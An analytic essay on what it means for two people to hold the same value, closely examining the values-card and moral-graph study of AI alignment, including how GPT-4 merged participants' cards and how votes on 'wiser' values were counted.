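# Testing whether different people hold the same value

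## What it means for two people to hold the same value

Two people can both say that they value honesty and still look for quite different things when they decide how to speak. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, a paper on how to choose the values that developers train into AI models, illustrates the difference with three values. Someone who holds the first, "Honest Exchange", thinks about how a listener might misread them, looks for the precise phrase, and leaves openings for the other person to reply. Someone who holds "Embodied Authenticity" checks whether the words match what they feel to be true, and speaks from the heart even when that is risky. The third value, "Epistemic Humility", belongs to someone who fits the strength of a claim to the strength of the evidence.

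Anyone who collects values from many people and wants to treat some of the answers as one has to ask when two people hold the same value. Survey researchers face this question when they compare countries, and AI researchers face it when they want a model to follow values that the public shares. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, ask whether people who upvote the same short comment have the same value, and they want each value to be specific enough that one can name the group who share it. In all these cases, researchers work with articulated values, which the holder or somebody else has put into words, and two people's values can match in wording but in little else.

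Voters can differ over honesty much as Ruth and Tom do. *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "belief-speaking", which concerns only whether speakers express what they think and feel, from "truth-seeking", which means looking for accurate information and being ready to change one's mind. A voter who takes honesty to be belief-speaking can call a politician honest even when fact-checkers reject the politician's claims, which a voter who takes it to be truth-seeking will find absurd. Yet both would tick "honesty" on a list of things they want in a leader. Tom is close to belief-speaking, but Ruth isn't quite a truth-seeker. She cares about getting her meaning across intact, and a person can do that scrupulously with a claim she has never checked. The two published ways of dividing up honesty therefore don't match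 exactly.

### Four kinds of sameness

Ruth and Tom accept the same words, but whether they hold the same value depends on what else sharing a value requires. There are at least three other possible requirements: that they attend to the same considerations, that they count the same cases as examples, and that they give the value the same priority relative to their other values.

Agreement on words is the easiest kind to reach. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994) notes in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. They can all be sincere, because they have accepted a principle without settling what it requires. That openness has let legislators who might never have agreed on detailed rules agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave others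 to work out what that meant.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person attends to when choosing, and they count only considerations that matter to the person for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open and that it allows the intimacy she wants, but only the intimacy belongs to a value. They record such considerations on a values card, a short text with a title, a summary and a list of the considerations. Two cards state the same value only if people following the two lists would attend to exactly the same things, a standard that Ruth and Tom clearly don't meet.

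People may endorse the same abstract value but link it to different behaviour, which is the starting point of *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). Psychologists use the word "instantiation" for a concrete act or situation that a person takes to be an example of a value. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a factory that pollutes the region around it. Two people argue from the same value, but one defends the factory because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community, and the other opposes it because pollution harms the community.

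Priority concerns which value a person puts first when two conflict, as honesty and tact can. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, suggest that people can sometimes settle this conflict with a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when honesty should give way and when tact should. People who lack such a value, or who disagree about what respect demands, will put honesty first in different situations. But a single choice is poor evidence of a person's priorities. Tzeng and Dignum imagine an employee who values honesty and whose manager tells her to withhold something from a client during negotiations. She may comply this once and still rank honesty as highly as before.

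Two people can easily be the same in one of these ways but not another. Suppose Ruth and Tom have each made a mistake at work that nobody has noticed. Both think that honesty requires them to own up, but they attend to different things. Ruth thinks her colleagues would otherwise go on with a wrong picture of what happened, while Tom thinks keeping quiet would feel like acting a part. Sunstein gives a public example: people agree that protecting endangered species is important, some because they believe in a duty to nature, some for the sake of ecological stability, and some because an obscure species might one day yield a medicine. This pattern interests him most because judges have to decide who wins a case and often can't agree on the deepest reason why.

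Two people can also attend to the same considerations and reach different verdicts. Suppose Clara and Ruth attend to exactly the same things. On a bad morning, a colleague asks Clara how she is, and she answers "fine". Clara thinks everyone hears this as a greeting, so it misleads nobody. Ruth thinks the colleague will believe it, so she counts it as a small lie. They look for the same thing but disagree about a fact, which is how the colleague will understand the answer. A longer list of what each woman attends to would sometimes reveal a difference, as someone who defines values by attention might reply. But no list determines what people will believe about a particular situation, so even people who match on every item can reach different verdicts.

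Suppose now that Ruth and Clara agree in every case about what is honest, and a friend shows them a dull first novel. Both know that praise would be dishonest. Ruth tells the friend the truth, while Clara puts kindness first, praises the book and feels bad about it. They differ only in how much priority they give honesty. Tom also tells the friend the truth, because he couldn't bring himself to praise the book. If all three answered a questionnaire about how important honesty is in their lives, Ruth and Tom might well give the same answer and Clara a lower one, although what Ruth means by honesty is much closer to what Clara means than to what Tom means.

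Two people can hold the same value and use different names for it. A friend of Ruth's who speaks to people the same way she does may call it clarity, or fairness to the listener, and think "honesty" is too grand a word.

The kind of sameness that matters depends on how the answer will be used. A court can often manage with agreement on the case before it. A developer who wants a model to handle unforeseen situations has more reason to care whether people agree on the relevant considerations, and also needs agreement on priorities when two values conflict. Agreement on words alone is the easiest kind to collect, but it helps the developer very little.

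### Holding, approving and accepting

Ruth, Tom and Clara have all held the values in the examples so far, but a person can also approve of a value without holding it. Tom may read a description of Ruth's way of speaking, admire it, and be glad that his doctor talks like that, yet never pay attention to his own phrasing.

*Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) distinguishes valuing something from approving of it, and sets out four conditions that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler places on valuing something for its own sake. The person believes that the thing is good or worthy, is prone to feel various emotions about it, experiences those emotions as fitting, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. Approval requires only the belief. People can reasonably approve of more things than they value, since they have limited time and feeling but can judge the worth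 of any number of things. Kubala's examples are pursuits such as opera and football, but the distinction also applies to honesty, and the condition about reasons for action is close to what Klingefjord and colleagues mean by attention.

Kubala himself argues the reverse, that people can value a thing without believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time. While in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs. He gets frustrated when Spain scores and feels no shame about any of this, but if asked, he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala rejects the reply that Rafael must have an unacknowledged belief in football's worth, because the only evidence for that belief would be the emotions and habits it is supposed to explain. If Kubala is right, a person may reject a written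 statement of a value he holds, which is a problem for any test that relies on self-report.

Accepting something as a fair compromise is also different from sharing a value. Suppose Tom and Ruth are on a committee that writes the rules for a newsletter. Tom may vote for a rule requiring contributors to check each sentence for possible misreadings, because the members have to live with one another and the committee heard his side. He can do this without holding the value behind the rule or even thinking much of it. Edelman and colleagues describe a tradition in philosophy, social contract theory, that explains norms in roughly this way, as terms that people with different interests can justify to one another.

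A single study can include both questions. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and whether their own value had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph. The moral graph is a network whose arrows record which values participants judged wiser than others in a given context. A yes to the fairness question is evidence about the procedure and its outcome, but a participant can answer yes without ever making choices based on the value that ranked highest.

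### False matches and false differences

A test of whether two people hold the same value can make two kinds of error. It can produce a false match, where researchers conclude that the two people share a value when they don't, or a false difference, where researchers conclude that they hold different values when they hold the same one.

Vague wording is an obvious source of false matches. Edelman and colleagues mention the slogan "Family Values", which one person may use as shorthand for a considered view of child welfare and another to signal political loyalty. Politeness is another source, because a person who has just talked at length with a friendly interviewer may find it easier to accept the summary than to quibble. A third source is suggestion, which acts earlier, while the person is still forming an answer. Edelman and colleagues warn that in a long dialogue with an AI system, it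 becomes hard to tell what users would have said on their own from options that the model proposed and they simply accepted.

Two people can accept the same statement of a value but disagree about what it requires. In an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce, a chatbot talked with a Christian participant about abortion and then offered a card titled "Religious Adherence", about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only if the user was a Christian, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot explained the card's purpose and asked again. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value. Someone who wants the chatbot to encourage all users in their own faiths could accept the same card, although this participant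 had objected to that.

False differences arise when people describe the same value in different ways. "I say exactly what I mean" and "I try not to leave anyone with the wrong idea" may describe the same habit. Descriptions can also differ because one person writes a paragraph and the other a line, or because one is thinking of a patient and the other of a child.

Psychologists have long known about two errors in how they name their measures. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) defines the jingle fallacy as giving the same label to measures of different things, and the jangle fallacy as giving different labels to measures of the same thing. For instance, researchers can use the label "orderliness" for both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", two statements that have little to do with each other. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) adds that researchers have recently paid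 most attention to the jangle fallacy, in part because standard statistical tools make redundant labels fairly easy to detect. Researchers who study values have a further reason to overlook the jingle fallacy, because a shared word looks like agreement, which is often what they hoped to find.

A stricter criterion won't remove both errors at once. Two people's lists of considerations rarely match exactly, so someone has to decide how much the lists can differ before they count as different values. The same difficulty arises when researchers compare psychological scales, and according to *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), it has no single, straightforward answer. Under a loose criterion, Ruth and Tom both value "speaking truthfully", while under a strict one, even Ruth and her closest ally hold different values because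 their lists differ by one item. The loose criterion is the greater risk for a developer who wants to announce that the public agrees on a value, since it can count people as agreeing when they don't, but the strict one is the greater risk for someone counting a value's supporters, who may end up split among a dozen near-identical entries.

Researchers have tried three kinds of test. In a recognition test, they show a person a text written by or for someone else and ask whether it states the person's own value. This tests for shared considerations only if the text spells them out; otherwise it tests for little more than shared words. In coding, independent people or models label a text with the value it expresses, so their agreement is about the considerations an outsider can find in the text. In group comparisons, researchers ask whether whole populations give a value the same priority,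 link it to the same cases, or accept the same statement of it.

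## Values cards: merging one person's card with another's

Klingefjord and colleagues tried out their definition of a value on 500 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot interviewed each participant and wrote a values card, and participants then compared other people's cards to produce the arrows of the moral graph. The finished graph contained only 85 cards, because whenever two participants seemed to hold the same value, the researchers let one card stand for both. They call this merging "deduplication", and the card that is kept is the canonical card.

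97% of participants got as far as a card. If each of them left with one, about 400 people, or four in five, ended up with a card that the chatbot had first written for somebody else. According to *Our Tech*, a web page by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the study, merging means that "we can tell when two people have the same value", but this is true only if the merges were right.

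### From interview to card

Each participant chose one of three hypothetical questions to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and the chatbot asked questions until it could write a card. The process, including the later comparisons, took a median of 15 minutes.

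Few people answer such a question by listing what they pay attention to. They usually offer a goal, a rule or a slogan, so Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot several follow-up questions. It could ask what participants pay attention to when they make a choice based on the value, or what good thing a rule is meant to make possible. It could also ask for a story from their own life or, if they had none, about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. Even participants who began with "Abortion is murder" ended up with a values card.

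Asking participants about someone they admire may not show what they value themselves. Tom admired Ruth's way of speaking but never spoke that way. Many of the cards also describe how a chatbot should behave, such as "ChatGPT should inspire and instill discipline." A lenient father might want that from a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation. So two people who accept the same card may agree on how ChatGPT should act without holding the same value themselves.

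The interview's definition of a value builds on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treated values as criteria of choice that give people a language for evaluating options, for example as noble or mundane. To make this precise enough to tell two people's values apart, Klingefjord and colleagues draw on research into how people search through options. At each small step, a person keeps or drops an option by some criterion, so a list of the criteria also records what the person paid attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues call each criterion on the list an attentional policy. They define a value as a set of these policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice, excluding those that are merely instrumental.

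On this definition, it should be simple to check whether two people share a value by comparing their lists of attentional policies. In a talk about the study, Klingefjord and colleagues said that cards make this "very easy", and that one can ignore the title and description because a model generated them. But GPT-4 also wrote the attentional policies, based on what the participant had told it.

The comparison reveals more when the lists are specific. The "Honest Exchange" card would separate Ruth from Tom because it includes attention to misreadings and precise phrasing. "Inspiring Discipline", a card from the parenting question, is much less specific. Its four items are examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. A father who wants strict bedtimes and a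 mother who wants two hours of piano a day could both follow every item. One item, strategies for instilling discipline, even looks merely instrumental, like checking whether a restaurant is open. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that attentional policies are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", which is fair for "Honest Exchange" but hard to defend for "Inspiring Discipline".

### How two cards become one

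The pool of canonical cards starts empty. When an interview ends, GPT-4 writes a card that the participant doesn't see yet. The software converts the card's attentional policies, but not its title or summary, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for canonical cards nearby. It then prompts the model to judge, by four criteria, whether any of those cards could state the same value. If one does, the participant sees that canonical card instead of their own and answers a question about how well it represents what they care about. If none does, the new card joins the pool for comparison with later cards.

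Two cards must meet all four criteria before they merge, and a model is well placed to judge only some of the criteria. The easiest to judge is that the cards must have roughly the same level of detail, which anyone can check by reading them.

Another criterion is that someone told to follow one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other. A model can make a reasonable guess at this, but only from the wording. If two cards both list "role models who embody discipline", GPT-4 will presumably treat the items as equivalent, even if one participant was thinking of a drill sergeant and the other of a cellist. Researchers could test this criterion directly by giving each list to a different group of people, presenting both groups with the same choices, and recording what each group noticed.

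The remaining criteria concern the people who hold the values. A person who articulated one card must feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If the lists differ, both people must regard the difference as an oversight and agree that their cards should be updated to match. Suppose Ruth's list includes openings for the other person to reply, and her friend's list doesn't. The friend may have forgotten to mention it, in which case they share a value, or she may find it tiresome when people keep inviting her to respond. Her card would read the same either way, so neither a model nor a human expert could tell which is true. The friend could, but only if someone pointed out the missing item and asked her.

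In the trial, the newcomer saw the canonical card without their own card next to it. The procedure has no step for showing the newcomer's list to the person behind the canonical card. The canonical card stays unchanged, and the newcomer's version is dropped.

The allowance for oversights is also hard to reconcile with the demand for identical attention. If two lists led people to attend to exactly the same things, the only differences left to excuse would be in wording. In practice, the model therefore has to decide which differences are important without a rule for doing so.

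*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post that set out an earlier version of the procedure before the trial, uses a simpler test. It counts two differently worded values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. Ruth and Tom each own up to an unnoticed mistake at work, but for different reasons. If they also chose alike in every other situation, the earlier test would merge their cards and the later criteria would keep them apart. Ruth and Clara attend to the same things but disagree about whether "fine" misleads a colleague, so the later criteria could easily merge their cards while the earlier test kept them apart. Because the two tests identify different kinds of sameness, a card count from one wouldn't be comparable with a card count from the other.

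Because the pool starts empty, the result also depends on who arrives first. Suppose GPT-4 merges any two cards that have two items in common. Ruth attends to misreadings, precise phrasing and openings for reply. Nadia attends to precise phrasing, openings for reply and the strength of the evidence. Paul attends to openings for reply, the strength of the evidence and reasons to change his mind. If Nadia comes first, Ruth and Paul both merge into her card, and the graph shows one value with three holders. If Ruth comes first and Nadia second, Nadia merges into Ruth's card, but Paul has only one item in common with it and starts his own. The graph then shows two values, even though each person attends to the same things as before.

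This couldn't happen if the model merged only identical cards, because if Ruth's value is identical to Nadia's and Nadia's to Paul's, then Ruth's is identical to Paul's, but close resemblance doesn't carry over in this way. The researchers could have measured the effect without recruiting anyone, by shuffling the order of the interviews, running the merging again and seeing how the 85 cards changed. In *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, an online discussion of the study, a reader asked whether the team had data of this kind, on how the results change when they vary the process in sensible ways.

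### What 95% approval shows

After the process, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merges, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. This is the researchers' most direct evidence that GPT-4 merged the right cards. They think further adjustments could raise the figure to 99%.

They also argue for taking participants' word. They suggest that people become familiar with a way of paying attention only by choosing it regularly, so it is hard to claim a value that one has never used. If so, participants who saw somebody else's list should have noticed when the items were foreign to them. That is plausible for specific lists. Tom would probably say that a card about anticipating misreadings didn't describe him. It is much less plausible for "Inspiring Discipline", since anyone who has been to school is familiar with role models who embody discipline.

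The study lacked the comparisons needed to interpret the 95%. Participants saw no decoy, a card that should not have fitted them, so nobody knows how many would have accepted almost any sensible card. They also judged the merged card from memory, without their own card next to it. A person who reads three familiar items can easily overlook that a fourth is missing. Showing both cards would have been easy, because GPT-4 had already written the participant's own.

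Human coders could have compared a few hundred pairs of these cards, some that GPT-4 had merged and some that it had kept apart, and judged which pairs stated the same value. Their answers would also have covered false differences, which the 95% figure leaves out because it concerns only people whose cards the software merged. Two people with separate canonical cards may well have held the same value, but nobody asked them whether they did.

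Even without these comparisons, the question was easier to say yes to than the criteria for merging. Two cards should merge only if each captures "fully" what the other person cares about, but participants reported that the card represented them "well". They also read the card's title, which the search for matches had ignored, so a churchgoer could accept a card called "Religious Adherence" because of its title alone.

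The team meant the cards to be easy to accept. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* presents the model's wording as an advantage because it helps people of different ideologies accept the same card. *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, says the chatbot looks beneath slogans and usually finds "a relatable, more universal value that many would agree with". It adds that some rules have no value beneath them, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. Looking beneath slogans makes sense because a slogan can hide a motive that its opponents would recognise as their own. But the easier a card is to accept, the less a person's acceptance shows about whether they hold the value on it.

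Edelman and colleagues recommend values cards as one way to avoid mistaking a model's suggestions for the user's own values. Yet a values-card interview also ends with a model proposing a text and a person accepting it. The list format may limit what the model can propose, but it doesn't show whether the person would have said the same thing unprompted.

### A card with a limit left off

A participant's yes can conceal a lot, as it did in the interview that produced the card "Religious Adherence". The participant, a Christian, accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". He or she had begun the conversation by saying that abortion was murder and that the baby had a soul. When the researchers had GPT-4 score the opening answers, it rated this one the most ideological response to the abortion question.

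When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, the participant described a pregnancy scare in college. They said they would have had an abortion at the time because they were mostly concerned about themselves, but that they had since matured in their faith. Asked what they paid attention to when they looked back, they mentioned how other people would feel, how scared and worried they had been, and how they hadn't considered the full outcome of their actions. They also said they turned to the Bible for guidance.

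The card lists situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The participant never mentioned loyalty, blessing, or anything much like them. The card also omits the Bible and other people's feelings, which the participant had mentioned. GPT-4 may have taken the card from the pool, with wording from somebody else's interview. The participant would have seen the same thing on screen whether or not it had.

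Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants can edit a card until they are satisfied. Changing "the user" to "the Christian user" would have been enough here, but the chatbot instead explained that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. When the participant still refused, the chatbot asked only about their own conversations with ChatGPT.

That explanation didn't match the project's purpose. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the team wanted one model that Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures could all consider wise. The card went into the section on religion in the moral graph, which was meant to guide such a model. The participant had agreed only to a rule for their own conversations, and had added a condition to it.

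Klingefjord and colleagues consider the interview a success because, in their view, it uncovered the participant's attentional policies and produced a card with much less ideology than the opening message. The card is milder, but it omits a limit that the participant regarded as a matter of faith. The participant's personal conviction, that one should follow Christ, had to become guidance for a chatbot that talks to everyone. The chatbot could encourage Christianity, as the participant believed it should, or encourage whatever religion the user holds, which is the version GPT-4 wrote.

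Suppose that a Muslim participant who wants ChatGPT to help all users live by their own religions accepts the same card. Neither this person nor the Christian participant would call the difference between them an oversight or agree to change their card. By the study's criteria, they hold different values, but the moral graph would record one value with two supporters. A single transcript can't show how often this happened among the 85 cards, but it does show that a limit can disappear even when the participant states it three times.

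### Votes on other people's cards

Participants also voted on cards from other people's interviews. They saw a mix of cards written for the question they had chosen and for the other two questions, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. They argue that if a card applied only to the situation it came from, participants would have selected only cards from their own question. Values that generalise would help developers, who can't interview people about every situation a model will face.

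The other possibility is that the cards are generic. "Inspiring Discipline" came from the question about the boy and his homework, but it mentions neither children nor schoolwork. Under "Igniting Curiosity", from the same question, ChatGPT should spark genuine curiosity in the user and look for the moments when the user's eyes light up. That advice would suit nearly any conversation. If most cards are like that, participants would choose them equally often whichever question the cards came from, without having settled what any card requires.

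A card can apply to many situations without being generic. Ruth's concern for how a listener might misread her is specific, yet she can apply it at work, at home and in a letter to the tax office. A generic card applies widely because it excludes so little. The vote counts can't distinguish the two kinds of card, since both would produce equal percentages. The chatbot's instructions also affect how general the cards are. Klingefjord and colleagues say they can tune the cards' specificity so that the cards carry over to new situations, so their generality was partly a design choice.

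The software's method of choosing cards makes the result even harder to interpret. It took the twelve cards with the highest rate of votes per showing and the twelve newest, ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the participant's own card, and showed the top six. Someone who had talked about abortion and wise mentors would tend to see parenting cards that also involved mentors. Cards that weren't useful outside their original question would often have been filtered out before anyone could reject them. This undermines the researchers' reading, because they mainly used cards that already resembled the participant's own to test whether values carry over. It also undermines the rival reading, because specific cards could have produced equal percentages after the same filtering.

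When voting, participants left more than 60% of the cards unselected, even though the software had picked popular or recent cards close to their own. This is some evidence against the worry that they would accept any sensible text, although choosing the wisest cards from a set of six is a different task from saying whether one card represents you.

Researchers could test whether the cards are specific by asking people who share a canonical card to judge the same chatbot answers. If the card captures a value they share, they should mostly agree about which answers follow it. If it is generic, the strict father and the piano mother will pick different answers and both cite "Inspiring Discipline". *OpenAI x DFT* describes a similar plan to generate answers from the cards and check that participants felt the answers represented the values as they had meant them.

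### Work since the trial

The team intended to go well beyond three questions and one country. *OpenAI x DFT* proposes a run with 100 questions and participants from around the world, at a cost of $50,000 for recruitment and computing. A global run would be a harder test for merging, since people who write similar lists in Ohio and Lagos may have different situations in mind. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their interviews work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

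The follow-up work turned to synthetic data. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned to generate the data, fine-tune an open-source model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result. His closing report gives no findings and refers readers to the team's newsletter. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, a list of its projects, describes the larger moral graph as synthetic and still in progress. A synthetic graph might help to train a model, but if a model also supplies the values, there are no two people whose cards one could compare.

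As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a larger run with human participants or an independent replication of the merging. The most useful outside criticism is still a comment in *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, from the reader who had asked about changes to the process. He argued that the format chosen for values mainly determines how much people spell out themselves and how much they leave to the model's common sense, which nobody can inspect. He was discussing how a model acts on the cards, but his point applies equally to merging, because GPT-4 uses the same common sense to decide whether a one-item difference between two lists matters. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes reading the lists, but it would still have to guess whether Ruth's friend had left an item out on purpose.

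## Values cards: agreement between Republicans and Democrats

Most pairs of participants still had separate cards after the merging. The boldest claim about the trial is in *OpenAI x DFT*, which reports that Republicans and Democrats started from different values but came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use in answering a question about abortion, while still disagreeing about abortion itself. Their cards differed slightly, and the agreement was about which values were wiser than others.

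In the abortion case, for instance, participants thought it better to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They also preferred helping her find mentors or explore her options to giving her a bulleted list of viewpoints. People can accept all of these judgements about how to give advice whether they hope the girl will keep the baby or hope she will feel free not to. This is what the team wanted from a single model for both parties, but it also means that the agreement is much narrower than agreement about abortion itself.

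### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" in a narrower sense than usual. A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need to choose by the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was really important about the other, an idea they take from Taylor, or balance it with other important values, an idea from the philosopher Chang.

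Someone who tries to keep every promise may realize that what mattered was whether other people could rely on them. If they now attend to that and no longer need a separate rule about promises, the new value has clarified the old one. Respect for the listener would be a balancing value, because it can settle a conflict between honesty and tact.

Some changes of value don't count as gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues call these shifts in focus, in which a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. In their example from the parenting question, participants saw neither "Igniting Curiosity" nor a value about fostering a healthy family environment as better than the other, because a parent who moved between them would have started caring about something else.

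The definition doesn't require a final standard of right and wrong. It is still demanding, because even if the new value is better than the old one, the old one must also have become unnecessary.

### Three stories and a vote

Few people could apply that definition to two bare lists of attentional policies, so the researchers had GPT-4 write stories. It first grouped cards that might be wiser and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it wrote what good thing both values were really about, what this clarified about the first value, and how that value's attentional policies should change. It then used these notes to write a short first-person story about someone who moves from the first value to the second.

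Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The software chose stories whose cards resembled the participant's own. Klingefjord and colleagues list the possible answers as yes, no and not sure. *OpenAI x DFT* lists four: wiser, less wise, moved to an unrelated or parallel concern, and not sure. With only the first three options, a "no" could come from a participant who thinks the change was a mistake or from one who thinks it was only a shift in focus.

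One story leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", in the context "When motivation is an issue". In its notes, GPT-4 wrote that the wish to instil discipline was really a wish for achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive both more powerfully than discipline alone. It then replaced each item on the discipline card, for example changing strategies for instilling discipline to guiding the user towards their passions.

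Participants saw the two cards and the finished story, but not the notes. The story's narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success and pushed through routines, often feeling exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Enough voters thought the narrator had become wiser, so the moral graph has an arrow from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity".

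The cards came from the question about the ten-year-old who won't do his homework, but the story is about an adult who gives up joyless routines for astronomy. That adult may well have become wiser. The boy's parent has a different problem, because the boy is already absorbed in his computer. A voter could approve of the adult's change and still want the boy's computer switched off at seven.

Voters also didn't have to apply the definition. Under it, a voter who thinks the narrator will still need some discipline, perhaps once the astronomy involves mathematics, should say no, because the old value is still necessary. But the question was only whether the person had become wiser, and most people would call someone wiser for adding curiosity to discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories make it more likely, but not certain, that voters use "wiser" in the intended sense.

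### How many votes stand behind an arrow

The finished moral graph has 100 arrows between its 85 cards. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, a loop of arrows that each point to a wiser value but lead back to the start, and they ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. About 4% of the time, no balancing value could settle a conflict, and they left those conflicts out too.

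*OpenAI x DFT*, published five months before the paper, gives different figures. It counts 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider, and says the team dropped 2 of them because voters disagreed about the direction. Neither account explains how 71 candidates became 100 arrows. The paper may count an arrow once for each context in which it applies.

Dropping 2 of the 71 arrows leaves 69, or 97%. This is probably the source of the "approximately 97% agreement" in Podcasts Distilled's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a summary of an interview with Edelman. If so, the 97% is the share of arrows that remained and doesn't measure how many Republicans and Democrats agreed with each other.

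It also leaves out some kinds of disagreement. The team's second rule removed an arrow if the answers were too scattered across the four options. Suppose a third of voters call a change wiser, a third call it a parallel concern and a third are unsure. There is no consensus among them, even though none of them said that the arrow points the wrong way. *OpenAI x DFT* doesn't say how many arrows the second rule removed.

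The small number of votes per arrow is a more serious limit. If all 500 participants voted on three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. That is seven or eight from each party if the sample was split equally between Republicans and Democrats. Any independents would lower the party figures, and so would votes on candidates that never became arrows.

With so few votes, a real difference between the parties can easily go unnoticed. According to Podcasts Distilled, the team dropped an arrow if 10% of voters disagreed with it. If seven Republicans and eight Democrats voted on an arrow, it would stay in the graph as a point of agreement only if at most one of them disagreed. For an arrow that 30% of Republicans and no Democrats would reject, the chance of this is 0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 33%.

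The same 1,500 votes would have been far more informative if spread over fewer arrows. With 15 arrows, each could have had 100 votes, about 50 from each party.

Neither the paper nor *OpenAI x DFT* breaks down the votes on any arrow by party. The team could publish this breakdown, since it has released its data and has already searched it by party for another purpose. But for most arrows, the breakdown would compare a few Republicans with a few Democrats.

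The single cycle is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a graph with barely more than one arrow per card would have few cycles even if the voters agreed on very little. Drawing 100 arrows at random among 85 cards would produce one or two cycles of three to five cards on average. The real arrows are bunched by topic, which makes cycles more likely, so finding only one is still some evidence of agreement.

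### Two parties and a third value

The team searched for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values, but each had judged the same third value to be wiser than their own choice. *OpenAI x DFT* reports many such cases and presents them as the two sides coming together.

One Republican and one Democrat are enough to make an instance. If the sample had 250 of each, there were 62,500 possible pairs, and some would fit the pattern even if the parties disagreed about most things. To show that the parties converge, the team would have to compare the pairs that agreed on a third value with the pairs that could have agreed on one but didn't.

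The two people in such a pair also voted on different stories. Suppose Walter, a Republican, starts from a card about finding wise mentors, and Denise, a Democrat, starts from a card about letting people make their own choices. Both approve of a third card, about helping people think critically about different perspectives. Walter has read about someone who used to do whatever a mentor advised and then learned to weigh the advice. Denise has read about someone who prized free choice and then learned that uninformed choices aren't very free. Each thinks the third card improves on their own starting card, but neither has judged the other person's starting card.

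Walter and Denise may also expect different results from critical thinking. Walter thinks a girl who reflects carefully will keep the baby, while Denise thinks reflection will free the girl from pressure at church. Both can sincerely want ChatGPT to encourage critical thinking and might still argue over almost every sentence of its answer.

A person can approve of the third card without holding the value on it. Walter and Denise have said that a fictional person became wiser, much as Tom could admire Ruth's way of speaking without adopting it. Klingefjord and colleagues note that participants could judge a moral change without having lived through it, but they also defend the values cards on the ground that people become familiar with a value only by regularly acting on it. Both claims can be true, but if they are, a vote for an arrow is poor evidence that the voter holds the value it points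 to.

Shared approval may be enough for a developer. A company that wants one chatbot for the whole country needs Walter and Denise to accept how it behaves, and they can do that for different reasons. But shared approval is much weaker support for Edelman's broader view, which Podcasts Distilled reports, that people's personal values differ less than one would expect.

### The same story in reverse

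GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. In one story, an astronomer begins exhausted and ends up delighted, so a reader who thinks the change was unwise has to disagree with how the story presents it. The simplest check would be to reverse some of the stories and show them to other participants.

In one possible reversed story, the narrator used to follow every enthusiasm. She bought a telescope, a guitar and a set of chisels, and gave up each hobby when it became difficult. Then she met a cellist who practised scales every morning, whether she felt like it or not. The narrator began practising the guitar the same way. A year later she could play for her friends, and she now sees that curiosity had only got her started.

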